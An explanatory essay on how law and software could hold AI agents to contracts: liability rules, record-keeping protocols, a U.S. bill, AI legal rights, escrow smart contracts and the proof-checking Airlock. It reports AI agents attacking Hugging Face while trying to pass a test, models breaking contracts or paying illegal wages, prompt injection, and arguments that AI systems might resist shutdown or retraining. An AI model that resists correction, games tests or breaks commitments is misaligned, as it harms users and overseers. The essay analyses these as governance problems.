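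Rewards and penalties work on people because people want money and freedom. Kolt quotes the legal scholars Mark Lemley and Bryan Casey, who wrote that robots "will maximize whatever they are programmed to maximize". A developer could program an agent to maximize its own bank balance, but that would give it an incentive to put its own profits before its user's. The philosopher Matthew Oliver pointed out that agency law exists largely to control such conflicts, so it would be odd to build one in. Penalizing an agent also wouldn't prevent the many failures that have nothing to do with motives, such as a chatbot misstating a refund policy.

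Monitoring is difficult because firms use software agents to save human work, and paying someone to check every action would use up most of the saving. A second program could watch the first, but it may have the same flaws. A developer can also run copies of one system for millions of people at once, which adds to the problem. Punishment may also come too late. A program that makes one sale per second would make more than 31 million sales while a court spent a year on the first complaint. Deleting the program could be expensive for a firm that depends on it, and Kolt adds that capable software might resist a shutdown.

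Corporations raise some of the same problems. Like software, a corporation can't go to prison, but a fine changes what it does because the people who own and run it don't want to lose money. Software also has an advantage over human employees because it can keep a detailed record of everything it does. Legal scholars disagree about whether threatening the people behind the software is enough, or whether the law also needs new records and institutions, or even a new kind of legal party.

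### Liability for the people and firms behind the software

The simplest proposal is to hold people and firms liable, rather than the software. Maarten Herbosch, a legal scholar at KU Leuven in Belgium, argues that tort law needs adjustments for software agents but not an overhaul, according to The Regulatory Review's *Regulating Agentic Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of recent scholarship. Herbosch thinks new difficulties arise only with complex systems and with systems that benefit third parties. He would treat flawed training data as a manufacturing defect. For cases where it is hard to show what caused the harm, he points to medical malpractice law, where courts have long had to separate the effects of a doctor's mistake from those of the illness.

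The experiments on unenforced promises support this approach. In ContractSim, models were the first to break a contract in about 13% of cases or fewer when the prompt included instructions that reduced such breaches. A firm that expects to pay damages has a reason to add those instructions. The Indian debt tribunals also suggest that lawmakers can change behavior without creating new duties, since borrowers repaid more reliably once banks could collect the same debts more easily.

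Existing rules may also cover more than they first appear to. Consumer Finance Monitor (2026) summarizes a podcast with Bridget McCormack, who heads the American Arbitration Association, and David Hoffman, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania. One rule they discussed is *ratification*, which makes a principal responsible for an unauthorized deal that the principal later accepts. If a firm's software orders 10,000 printers by mistake and the firm starts selling them, the firm will have trouble arguing that it never agreed to the purchase.

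They also expect class actions over errors that software repeats across thousands or millions of transactions. Although copying makes software hard to monitor, it would then make it easier to sue over. If a faulty shopping program cost each of 100,000 customers $50, none of them would sue alone, but a joint claim for $5 million would be worth a lawyer's time. However, American companies often require customers to arbitrate their claims one at a time, which could block the joint claim.

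The main objection is that the law may hold the wrong person liable. Christina Lee, a law professor at the University of San Diego, calls the developers of software agents "shadow principals". A developer can give a shopping program hidden instructions to favor stores that share revenue with the developer. The customer is the principal, but the developer has much of the control. Lee argues that agency law has no category for such a developer, so courts have no clear basis for imposing duties on one. Similarly, Rose asked for a $200 printer and is bound by the purchase of a $2,000 one, although only the provider could have made the software obey her limit.

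Kolt proposes asking who could have prevented the harm and who can afford to pay for it. In Rose's case, the answer to both questions is the provider. The answers can also differ, for example when a startup with no money builds a faulty program and a large bank uses it. Kolt also sees a risk in holding software built for a particular field to a higher standard of care. Rich developers might leave such software to poorer firms, which would build it less safely and be less able to pay when it fails.

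Even with the right defendant, this approach mainly helps at two of the six steps, by giving the victim a responsible party (step 2) who can usually pay (step 6). It does little for detection or proof. The volunteers in Project Deal wouldn't have known that a weaker model had cost them money, and the Australian government didn't know about the Medicare breach for 83 days. Ordinary contract damages don't increase to make up for losses that go unnoticed. A $500 claim is also still too small for most courts.

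### Proving what the software agreed to

In their April 2026 paper, *Agentic Commerce Needs Legal Infrastructure, and The Courts Are Coming*, McCormack and Hoffman argue that it would be a mistake to wait for courts to settle how the law applies to software agents. According to the American Arbitration Association's summary, *When AI Agents Transact, What Happens Next?*, they argue that judges and regulators will apply rules that nobody designed for autonomous software, probably with expensive, inconsistent and unpredictable results. They also doubt that ordinary competition between companies will solve the problem.

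Herbosch could reply that courts have always handled new technology this way, and Hoffman himself notes that judges have adapted old rules one case at a time. *Quoine* and the Air Canada case are recent examples. But *Quoine* took almost three years from the trades to the appeal judgment. The majority also limited its reasoning to programs that always respond in the same way, so firms using language models still don't know which rule applies to them.

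The American Arbitration Association's companion paper, *The Missing Layer in AI-Driven Commerce*, is by McCormack and David Fisher, who runs the software company Integra Ledger. They think that applying the law to a transaction requires knowing who is behind an action, whom they are acting for, what the parties agreed, and how far the software's authority went. In June 2026 the Association and Integra released the Legal Context Protocol, a free technical standard that deals mainly with what the parties agreed. Its founding contributors include Google, IBM and the online retailer Wayfair.

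The American Arbitration Association's *Introducing the Legal Context Protocol* describes a system in which a seller publishes its terms where software can find them. Before buying, the buyer's program downloads the terms and computes a *fingerprint*, a short code that changes if anyone alters even one word of the text. The program compares this code with the one the seller quoted. If they match and the program goes ahead with the purchase, the code becomes part of the payment record, and each side keeps a copy of the terms.

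Suppose the shop's terms allow returns within 30 days when Rose's software buys the printer. A week later the shop changes this to 7 days and claims it was always 7. Rose's copy of the terms will produce the code in the payment record, but the shop's new page won't. An arbitrator can check this in seconds without trusting either side. With such a record, the Wisconsin manufacturers Macaulay studied, who exchanged order forms with conflicting terms and never read each other's, would at least have known which form applied.

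The protocol repairs only part of step 4. The American Arbitration Association says that it "does not make an agreement enforceable", and the Association's *Who Governs Contracts Between AI Agents?* adds that it doesn't solve model mistakes or questions about a program's authority. In Rose's case, the protocol would prove the shop's price and returns policy, but not the $200 limit or whether the printer arrived or worked. Even a perfect record also doesn't fix a poor contract. None of the contracts in ContractSim covered what would happen if the caterer failed to deliver, so an arbitrator would have had to fill that gap from general law.

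A fixed record of the terms might discourage false claims, as employers' reports did in the Danish tax study. But an employer's report contains the amount the tax office needs to know, whereas most of what a buyer and seller might argue about happens after they agree on terms.

### Recording the limits on a program's authority

Other systems could record Rose's $200 limit. The Legal Context Protocol (2026) website counted more than twenty technical standards for purchases by software agents as of March 2026. Some, from companies such as Visa and Mastercard, identify the software or record what its user allowed it to spend. *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026), a guide by the law firm Goodwin, advises payment companies to record limits on the amount, the type of seller and the timing, and to ask for approval before riskier purchases. Goodwin warns that a voice command or a ticked box isn't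 enough, because the record has to show what the customer reviewed and authorized.

If the shop knows that Rose's software may spend only $200, a contract for $2,000 probably doesn't bind her. But the shop then also knows what she is willing to pay, and might charge $199 for a printer it would have sold for $150. In the bargaining game of Wyse and colleagues, the stronger player got more than twice as many points from the weaker one when the two could see each other's positions and chips. It would be better for Rose if her card company knew the limit and the shop didn't. The card company could then refuse the $2,000 payment without anyone having to go to court.

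### Faster decisions and easier collection

The protocol also lets buyers and sellers choose in advance which country's law will apply and who will settle their disputes. One option is *arbitration*, in which a private decision-maker rules on the case. According to the Legal Context Protocol website, winners can enforce the Association's awards in over 170 countries under a treaty called the New York Convention. Often, no comparable treaty covers ordinary court judgments. In the earlier example, a buyer with an 80% chance of winning and a 50% chance of collecting abroad had a claim worth 12 on average. If an arbitration award raised the chance of collecting to 80%, the claim would be worth about 19.

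A claim isn't worth pursuing if it costs more to bring than it could recover. The Paypers reports McCormack's view that trade between software agents needs dispute resolution at machine speed, but low cost may matter more than speed. The diamond and cotton trades show that private tribunals can be quick and cheap, but those tribunals could also threaten to expel members who ignored an award. An arbitrator who deals with strangers can't make that threat and needs a court to enforce the award. Collecting is even harder if the buyer paid in a cryptocurrency and nobody can reverse the payment, because the winner then has to find other assets belonging to the loser.

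These proposals are weakest against dishonest sellers. A seller who plans to vanish can make the same promises and publish the same terms as an honest one. The Association suggests that buyers could insist on published terms before they pay, but publishing a file is so easy that it proves very little. A buyer also needs to know that someone has checked who the seller is, which is closer to what the diamond club did when it displayed each applicant's photograph. Stricter checks, however, make it harder for honest newcomers to join.

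The Association sells arbitration and Integra sells a document-fingerprinting service, so both stand to gain if the idea is widely adopted. To limit this concern, they have made the protocol free and plan to hand it over to a neutral foundation.

Insurance could help when sellers are honest but can't pay. Shavell's analysis suggests that insurance encourages care if insurers can observe what their customers do, and detailed records of a program's actions would make this easier. But copies of a program can all fail at once, a problem car insurers rarely face. Suppose 1,000 drivers each have a 1% chance of causing $10,000 of harm in a year. Their accidents are mostly unrelated, so an insurer can expect to pay around $100,000 every year. If 1,000 firms use copies of one program, and there is a 1% chance each year that a hidden flaw makes every copy cause $10,000 of harm, the average annual cost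 is also $100,000. But the insurer pays nothing in most years and $10 million in a bad one, and unless it holds large reserves, it will go bankrupt when the victims need to be paid.

### The AI AGENT Act

Senator Mark Warner of Virginia wants to make some of this infrastructure compulsory. His bill, the U.S. Senate's *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (2026), has two main aims: to require large online platforms to let customers use software agents from other companies, and to impose duties on those agents and their providers. Warner published a draft on June 29, 2026, and introduced the bill on July 21. The Senate referred it to its commerce committee the same day, and it was still there at the end of July.

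Under the June draft, a platform counts as large if it has more than 50 million American customers or subscribers in a month. Providers would have to register with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main American consumer protection agency, before their software could use a platform's access point for software agents. The software would have to follow its user's directions and reasonable expectations, avoid benefiting itself at the user's expense, and act with the care of an ordinarily prudent person. It would also have to keep real-time records and show them to the user on request. Providers couldn't remove any of these duties in their terms of service.

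The draft would also let a program pass its authority to another company's program only with the user's specific permission, and the second program would then have the same duties as the first. When Rose's hotel booking changed from $200 to $200 a night, she had no clear claim against a travel company she had never heard of. Under the draft, the software would have needed her permission to involve that company, and each program involved would have had to keep records she could request.

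These rules would make it easier to identify the responsible firm, notice a breach and prove it. They would also help customers whose claims are too small to bring, who could complain to the FTC instead of suing. The FTC would have to count each affected user as a separate violation when setting a fine. If a provider's software steered 50,000 customers to expensive shops, a fine of even $100 per customer would come to $5 million. That would make a case like Project Deal worth pursuing, though the required records wouldn't reveal the loss, because they show only what one program paid and not what a better one would have paid.

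A fine wouldn't necessarily get Rose her money back. Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), another law firm, notes that the bill doesn't cover when software can bind its user to a contract, or how customers, sellers, platforms and providers should share the loss when software exceeds its authority. Its example is a customer who asks for "a good hotel in New York" and gets a far more expensive room than expected. The bill also doesn't settle who pays when a dishonest seller hides text on a web page that the software mistakes for its user's instructions (*prompt injection*). The June draft attributes violations to the provider only if there is a "pattern or practice" of them, so a single wrong printer might not count.

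Warner cited the Hugging Face break-in when he introduced the bill, but it isn't clear that the bill's duties would have applied. OpenAI was testing the software involved, and no customer had authorized it to shop or manage an account. A second bill in Warner's package, the Secure AI Development Act, addresses that kind of incident more directly because it would require secure testing of advanced models before their release. It would also create a system for reporting AI safety incidents, but reporting would be voluntary, so OpenAI could still have waited as long as it did to tell Australia about the Medicare breach.

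### Legal duties for the software itself

All these proposals rely on a person or firm that can control the software. Some scholars expect this reliance to become unrealistic and want the law to apply to AI systems directly. According to The Regulatory Review, Cullen O'Keefe and several coauthors argue that software for high-stakes work should refuse to break the law even when breaking it would benefit the software's principal. They would impose legal duties on such software without necessarily making it a legal person.

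O'Keefe and his coauthors propose that developers build compliance into the software instead of relying on penalties. The software would work out which laws apply and ask for help in difficult cases. Experiments suggest that current models would need a lot of work before they could do this. In the simulated labor market, five of eight models paid an illegal wage when they couldn't meet the employer's target lawfully. A duty on the software also wouldn't compensate victims, because the software has no money.

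### Contracts as a reason for AI systems to cooperate

Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, go much further and propose letting some future AI systems make contracts, own property and sue for wrongs done to them. These systems would be about as capable as people and have long-term goals that their developers didn't intend. The argument is about safety and doesn't depend on whether the systems are conscious.

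Salib and Goldstein start from current law, which treats an AI system as its developer's property. Suppose a company finds that a system shares only 40% of the company's goals, and that it could build a replacement that shares 80%. The company will want to switch the first system off or retrain it. Either would stop the system from achieving its goals, so it has a reason to resist, which gives people a reason to act against it sooner. Salib and Goldstein model this as a prisoner's dilemma in which defecting means trying to disable the other side.

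They reject two easier solutions. Threatening an AI system with punishment adds little, because the system already expects people to switch it off. Giving it a right not to be switched off doesn't solve the problem either, because the system can't be sure that people will respect the right as AI improves, and because the right benefits the system only by making people worse off.

Contracts can make both people and AI systems better off. For instance, people might provide computing power in return for a cure for a cancer. A court couldn't enforce a promise of peace between the two sides, because the worst kind of breach would leave nobody to sue. But it could enforce billions of ordinary trades, and either side would lose all its future trades by destroying the other. Suppose an AI system would gain 100 by attacking and 10 a year from trade. Ignoring any discount for the future, it does better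 to keep the peace if it expects more than ten further years of trade. The same calculation applies to people.

Courts would enforce the trades, and both sides would have a reason to keep the peace so that they could go on trading. The peace would be a self-enforcing agreement, which, as in the repeated cap swaps, makes cooperation possible but not certain. If each side still expects the other to attack, attacking first may remain its best choice. Salib and Goldstein accept that serious conflict could still happen in many ways even with these rights.

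Salib and Goldstein think that even an AI system that is better than people at every task could still gain from trading with them, though they accept that their argument fails for a system strong enough to overpower humanity reliably. The gain comes from what economists call *comparative advantage*. Suppose a system can earn $1,000 an hour designing drugs, but also has filing to do that would take it an hour and a human clerk five hours. Paying the clerk $20 an hour to do the filing costs the system $100 and frees it to earn $1,000.

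But a program can also copy itself. If running another copy for an hour costs $5, the system will use the copy for the filing instead of hiring the clerk. The clerk keeps the job only if computing power is so scarce that every copy has something more valuable to do. If computing power becomes cheap, the gains from trading with people shrink, which weakens the reason for peace.

AI systems also may not respond to incentives as the model assumes. The CoopEval models cooperated far more when they could sign enforceable contracts, and the ContractSim models broke fewer contracts after a reminder that they might lose future business. But these models had no property to protect, and their prompts specified what to maximize. When Okamoto and colleagues added a small fine to a rule, some models obeyed the rule less. A system that reacts to penalties this way might not weigh the value of future trade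 very carefully either. The software agents that attacked Hugging Face were trying to pass a test, so a right to own property would not have given them what they were after.

Salib and Goldstein could answer that they are writing about more capable systems. They consider current systems weak enough for people to control, and OpenAI managed to isolate the model mainly responsible for the attack. Their proposal is therefore hard to test now, and the rights might have to be in place before anyone could test it.

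In ordinary commerce, legal standing would fix the first, second and last of the six steps when no person or firm stands behind a program. The program could make a valid contract, a victim could sue it, and a court could take what it owned. *Superintelligence and Law* also covers programs as plaintiffs, such as one that buys market data and sues when the supplier doesn't deliver. Legal standing would not help anyone detect or prove a breach, and it could make collection harder when a firm does stand behind the program.

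### Shells and copies

Many legal scholars have worried that owners would use AI systems to shield themselves from liability. Kolt quotes Curtis Karnow, who wrote in 1996 that the temptation to treat sophisticated programs as independent legal entities, "thus absolving the humans involved, is powerful". Suppose a trading firm sets up a separate legal entity that consists of one program and $10,000. The program makes risky contracts, and the firm takes out the profits every month. If a contract goes wrong and the entity owes a customer $1 million, the customer can collect at most $10,000, because the firm has deliberately made the entity judgment-proof.

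Oliver, whom Kolt also quotes, sees a similar danger in applying ordinary agency law to software. A principal's liability for an agent's wrongs depends partly on how much control the principal had, so a firm could reduce its liability by controlling its software less.

Defenders of legal standing can reply that people already do this with ordinary companies. In a short version of their argument published by the Institute for Law & AI, Salib and Goldstein point out that corporations and countries have long had the rights they propose for AI. Lawmakers could require a program with legal standing to hold a minimum amount of money or buy insurance, and could also keep its owners liable. Salib and Goldstein would welcome laws that hold people responsible for misusing AI, but they don't expect those laws to be enough once AI systems can act without human oversight. The defenders' reply works when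 a program has a known owner who can pay, but then the victim could have sued the owner anyway. The case for standing is strongest when a program has no such owner.

A court would then have to decide what counts as one program. *How to Count AIs* (2026), by Yonathan Arbel and colleagues, calls this problem *individuation* and discusses what it means for liability. The Hugging Face attack shows how hard the counting can be. Davis Wright Tremaine reports that about 700 software agents carried it out, all running at the same time on models that OpenAI was testing. A court could count 700 wrongdoers, one for each model, or a single group. If it punished only the copies that took part, identical copies could still do the same thing, but punishing every copy of the model would also shut down those doing honest work for other people.

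A program that owes $1 million could also escape the debt by copying itself and sending all its money to the copy. The law identifies a company by its registration rather than its staff, so a company whose employees have all left still owes its debts, and courts can often recover money that it gave away to avoid paying. Lawmakers could do the same for AI systems by treating everything that runs under one registered name and account as one party. A creditor would then know whom to sue and where to look for the money, as long as the program could not hold money outside that account.

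## Enforcement by software instead of courts

A creditor who has to search for a program's money may find it already gone. The two sides of a deal can avoid this by handing the money to a neutral program before either of them performs. Such a program is called a *smart contract*, and it carries out terms of an agreement automatically once certain conditions hold. Nick Szabo developed the idea in the 1990s. In *Smart Contracts*, the UK Supreme Court judge Lord Hamblen (2024) recounts that Szabo called the vending machine the smart contract's "primitive ancestor" because it hands over a drink when someone puts in the right coins.

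### An escrow for the desk

*Escrow* is money that a third party holds until a deal is complete. The custom desk costs the seller $700 to build, sells for $800 and is worth $1,000 to the buyer. With a program holding the money, the sale could work like this:

1. The buyer sends the program $800, and the seller sends it a deposit of $200. Neither can take the money back alone.
2. The seller builds the desk and ships it.
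3. The program checks whether the delivery company has recorded a delivery by the agreed date.
4. If so, the program pays the seller $1,000, which is the price plus the deposit. If the date passes with no delivery on record, it pays the $1,000 to the buyer.

The seller earns $100 by delivering the desk and loses $200 otherwise. A buyer who receives no desk gets $1,000, which equals expectation damages with nothing added for delay. The buyer can't wait until the desk is finished and then offer only $500, because the program already holds the $800.

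If software enforces a contract, nobody has to sue or look for the loser's assets, so it doesn't matter if the seller is abroad, anonymous or close to bankruptcy. When GPT-5.6 Sol broke a contract in ContractSim, it usually did so by keeping the last payment, which an escrow would have made impossible.

The drawback is that the deposited money can't be used for anything else. A workshop with 1,000 open orders would need $200,000 in deposits, and a new firm may not have that much. Without the deposit, the buyer would get only a refund of $800 and lose the $200 gain from the deal.

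If the program ran on the seller's computer, the seller could change it. Many smart contracts therefore run on a *blockchain*, a record of transactions that many computers keep in identical copies, with nobody in charge of a master copy.

### Facts from outside

A program can't determine whether a desk has reached someone's house unless a person or a device reports it. Programmers call a source of outside facts an *oracle*. Hamblen points out that people who use an oracle have to trust whoever operates it. A seller who never built the desk would gain $1,000 from a false delivery record, so the seller has a reason to bribe a driver.

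A delivery company is often easier to trust than a stranger, because it has a reputation to protect and no stake in the price of the desk. But its records show only that a box arrived, and the box might contain scrap wood. The parties could pay an inspector to examine the desk, but the inspector would be doing part of a judge's job, and could make mistakes or take bribes too.

Some contract terms are also hard to turn into code. Prices and expiry dates are easy, but a promise to use "reasonable endeavours" would require someone to list in advance every action that counts as reasonable. Hamblen thinks financial derivatives suit smart contracts well, since many of their terms are formulas based on published prices.

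Software has even more trouble with events that nobody foresaw. In 1864 an English court heard a dispute over 125 bales of cotton due to arrive from Bombay on a ship called the *Peerless*. Two ships of that name were sailing from Bombay, one in October and the other in December, and the buyer and seller had each meant a different one. The court let the buyer refuse the cotton. Hamblen notes that a smart contract would have paid the seller automatically once its conditions were met, leaving the parties to argue later.

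### Checking every action before it happens

An escrow program controls only the money it holds, so it can't stop a software agent from overspending on a credit card or sending a passport to a thief. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) proposes a way to control these actions too.

In their system, the parties sign a contract written in a precise mathematical language. The contract contains clauses that must hold at every moment, and it can set a goal and a deadline. The software agent runs inside a sealed environment called the *Airlock*, which a third party can host. To do anything that affects what the contract protects, such as making a payment, the agent has to send the Airlock a request with a mathematical proof that the action complies with the clauses. The Airlock checks the proof and carries out the action only if the proof is correct. Otherwise it returns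 an error message, and the agent can try again or do something else.

This arrangement works because checking a proof is usually much easier than finding one. The agent finds the proof, and can get help from another program. Neither party has to trust the agent, because a false statement has no valid proof.

In one example, a family hires a travel agency's software agent to book three hotel nights for at most €2,000, including fees. The Airlock keeps a ledger of every payment it has authorized. To pay up to q when the ledger total is b, the agent has to prove that b + q ≤ 2,000.

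Suppose the first night costs €900. The ledger is empty, so the agent proves that 0 + 900 ≤ 2,000. The Airlock writes 900 in the ledger before instructing the payment provider to allow the charge, because otherwise a charge could arrive before the ledger included it. Two more nights at €500 each bring the total to €1,900. If the agent then requests a €150 room upgrade, it has to prove that 2,050 ≤ 2,000, which is false, so no payment goes out. The Airlock can block the payment without determining whether the agent miscalculated, sought a commission from the hotel or followed instructions hidden in an email.

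A simpler system could enforce a fixed rule, such as a maximum of €600 per night. The rule would also keep the family within budget, but it would reject the €900 room even though the three nights together cost less than €2,000. With proofs, the agent can divide the budget between the nights in any way.

The ledger records the most that each payment could come to, and its entries never go down. If the hotel charges only €850 of the €900 recorded for the first night, the agent can't spend the other €50. If the payment provider lets charges exceed their limit by 5%, the Airlock has to record €945 for a €900 payment.

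Rose could have used the same clause with a limit of $200. The $2,000 printer order would then have failed before it reached the shop, and she would not have had to tell the shop her limit or prove it to anyone later.

### What the proof depends on

Ciliberto and colleagues prove that the clauses hold at every moment from the start of the contract until it closes, even if the software agent is malicious. If the contract has a goal, the Airlock releases the agreed payment only when the goal has been met. If it has a deadline, the Airlock starts to pay out or close the contract by then. They also wrote the definitions and proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check them.

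These results cover one software agent working under one contract. Ciliberto and colleagues leave groups of agents and subcontracts to a second paper, so the results don't yet apply to a case like Rose's hotel booking, which passed through three companies' programs. They also depend on seven assumptions:

| Assumption | Example of a failure |
|---|---|
| The checker accepts only valid proofs | The checker has a bug |
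| The description of each tool covers everything that can happen when the agent uses it | A price rises faster than the description allows |
| The contract starts within its clauses, and the Airlock keeps it there between requests | The Airlock begins closing the contract too late to meet the deadline |
| The Airlock runs as designed | Someone changes the amount of a payment after the proof has passed |
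| The Airlock's records match the world | The payment provider charges more than the limit |
| The clauses give the parties the protection they want | The budget leaves out a cost that the family cares about |
| The agent can act only through the Airlock | The agent has its own copy of the card number |

These methods have an advantage over penalties because they don't require the agent to be honest or competent. The Airlock would block a forbidden payment even if the threat of a fine did not deter the model from attempting it.

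The Airlock does not fully solve the problem of outside facts. It can confirm that a message came from the hotel's booking service, but not that the hotel will keep the room. To judge quality, the parties can agree on an "expert", such as a language model with a fixed prompt, and treat its answer as final. In the travel example, the agent can book only hotels that the expert rates at least 7 out of 10. Ciliberto and colleagues acknowledge that a poor hotel could write its description to get a high rating.

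The guarantee also doesn't ensure that the work gets done. If the family puts the agency's €300 fee in escrow and the agency's software does nothing for 30 days, the family gets the €300 back but has no trip and no compensation for losing it. An agent that can't find proofs fast enough would leave the family in the same position, and Ciliberto and colleagues haven't yet measured how often this would happen.

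If a payment provider breaks its promise to respect spending limits, someone has to bear the loss. Ciliberto and colleagues suggest that the parties agree before signing who will be responsible if each assumption proves false. Part of that agreement could be enforced automatically, for instance through a refund from money set aside in advance, but a victim might still need a court to enforce the rest.

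### When the contract itself is wrong

Exact enforcement does harm if the contract doesn't match what the parties meant. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) makes this argument and compares contracts with the *reward functions* that define which outcomes count as good for an AI system. It argues that both are nearly always incomplete.

They use the example of a robot that earns a reward for each box it carries across a room. If someone later puts a vase in its path, the robot knocks it over, because its reward doesn't account for vases. A person with a contract that pays by the box would walk around the vase. The contract doesn't account for vases either, but the person knows that an employer, a court or other people would treat breaking one as wrong. Law and custom add *implied terms* to what the parties wrote. In another example, a farmer promises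 to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday. If a hurricane destroys the crop, the parties probably never meant the farmer to deliver anyway, but an escrow program would still take the farmer's deposit.

The same thing could happen with Rose's hotel. If the software that drafted her contract wrote the limit as $200 per night, the agent could overspend and still supply a correct proof for every payment. Ciliberto and colleagues give a similar example of a contract that requires a flight and a hotel but doesn't require them to be in the same place at the same time.

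People often ignore bad contract terms, as many cotton mills did when bad weather made one quality of cotton scarce. If a program had held the merchants' deposits, the mills would have had to agree to change the program before the delivery date.

Adding more terms doesn't always help, because a program can reward only what someone can measure. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield cite research on teachers' pay by Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom. If a school pays teachers by test scores, they may spend more time on test practice and less on creative problem-solving, so a fixed salary can be better.

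Ciliberto and colleagues accept the objection but reply that many deals are routine. For payments, bookings and access to documents, people could reuse templates that experts have already reviewed. Software could also look for outcomes that satisfy the clauses but that nobody would want, such as a hotel in the wrong city, and show them to the parties before they sign.

This reply works well for spending limits, which mean much the same thing to everyone, but less well for a kitchen renovation, where most disputes are about whether the work is good enough. A mistake in a popular template would also affect everyone who used it, though with so many users, someone would probably notice it sooner. Where a template covers only part of a deal, the parties still have to agree on the rest, and players in CT-Bench reached agreement more often with coded contracts than with contracts in ordinary language.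 For now, the case for exact enforcement is much stronger for limits on what software may do than for everything two parties owe each other.

Some contracts also shouldn't be enforced even if they say exactly what the parties meant. Two desk makers who can't get a court to enforce their price-fixing agreement could each deposit $50,000 in a program. If either firm lowered its prices, the program would give both deposits to the other. Ciliberto and colleagues recognize that their system could support harmful agreements like this, and suggest that some contracts might need approval before an Airlock accepts them. Someone would then have to decide which ones, as courts and legislators already do.

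### Letting courts correct the code

Most existing proposals combine software with ordinary law. The Law Commission, the official body that reviews the law of England and Wales, published *Smart legal contracts Advice to Government* in 2021. It deals with legally binding contracts in which code performs some or all of the duties, defines them, or both. According to the Commission's project page, *Smart contracts*, existing law can handle such contracts without a new statute, although judges will need to adapt some rules.

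According to the law firm Slaughter and May, the most widely used kind of software-enforced contract is written in ordinary language, and code only carries it out. If the code pays the wrong amount, the written contract shows the right one. Other contracts are partly in code, and a few could be entirely in code. The last kind is the hardest for courts, because there may be no text to compare the code with.

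The Law Commission recommends that judges ask what the code would mean to a "reasonable coder", someone who knows the programming language. Suppose Bob's program is supposed to send Alice 10 units of the cryptocurrency ether every week. After an unexpected upgrade to the language, it sends only 5 one week. Alice would have no complaint if the code meant whatever the computer did, but under the Commission's test she can argue that a reasonable coder would have read it as a promise to send 10. The test wouldn't help with the *Peerless*, because knowing a programming language doesn't help anyone work out which ship the parties meant.

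By the time a court hears the case, the code has usually moved the money. The court may be unable to erase the transaction from a blockchain, but it can order a second one that reverses it, as Norton Rose Fulbright's *Smart legal contracts under English law* explains. This works only if the court can reach the person who received the money and that person still has it. If the escrow program pays $1,000 to an anonymous seller for a box of scrap wood, the buyer can't collect anything by winning in court. Automatic payment then leaves the buyer, rather than the seller, trying to collect money.

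The program's design also determines who has to sue. If it pays the seller on delivery, an unhappy buyer must bring the case, and may not bother over a small sum. If it waits for the buyer's approval, a dishonest buyer can refuse and leave the seller to sue. One solution is for the program to hold the money for two weeks after delivery and follow an arbitrator's decision if the buyer complains. The arbitrator then acts as an oracle, and collection remains automatic. The parties also need to agree on who bears the loss if the code fails. A clause on this is among those the Law Commission recommends, according to Legal Futures' *No need for new laws on smart contracts, Law Commission says*.

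*Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) proposes applying the combination of code and law to everything a software agent does, not just to single contracts. Its authors say that current technical standards can show that an agent had permission to use a system, but not who is legally responsible for the agent. Under their *Autonomy Under Law Architecture*, a registry would link each AI system to a person or company. Each system would carry rules in a form that software can apply, and its actions would be checked against them as it acted. The rules could include the legislation and court decisions in force at that moment. Courts would still handle disputes afterwards, and would have a record of who was responsible.

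Registration would give victims someone to sue, which neither an escrow program nor an Airlock does by itself. But checking whether an action complies with a statute is harder than checking a spending limit, which has one correct answer. Lawyers can disagree for years about what a statute requires, and a program would have to choose an interpretation before each action. If it chose wrongly, it would repeat the mistake until someone corrected it. Blycha and colleagues list drafting and participants outside the framework among the limits of their design, and testing it in practice among the open questions. A fraudulent seller would have good reason to stay outside, so the registry would protect buyers only if they, or the platforms they use, refused to deal with unregistered software.
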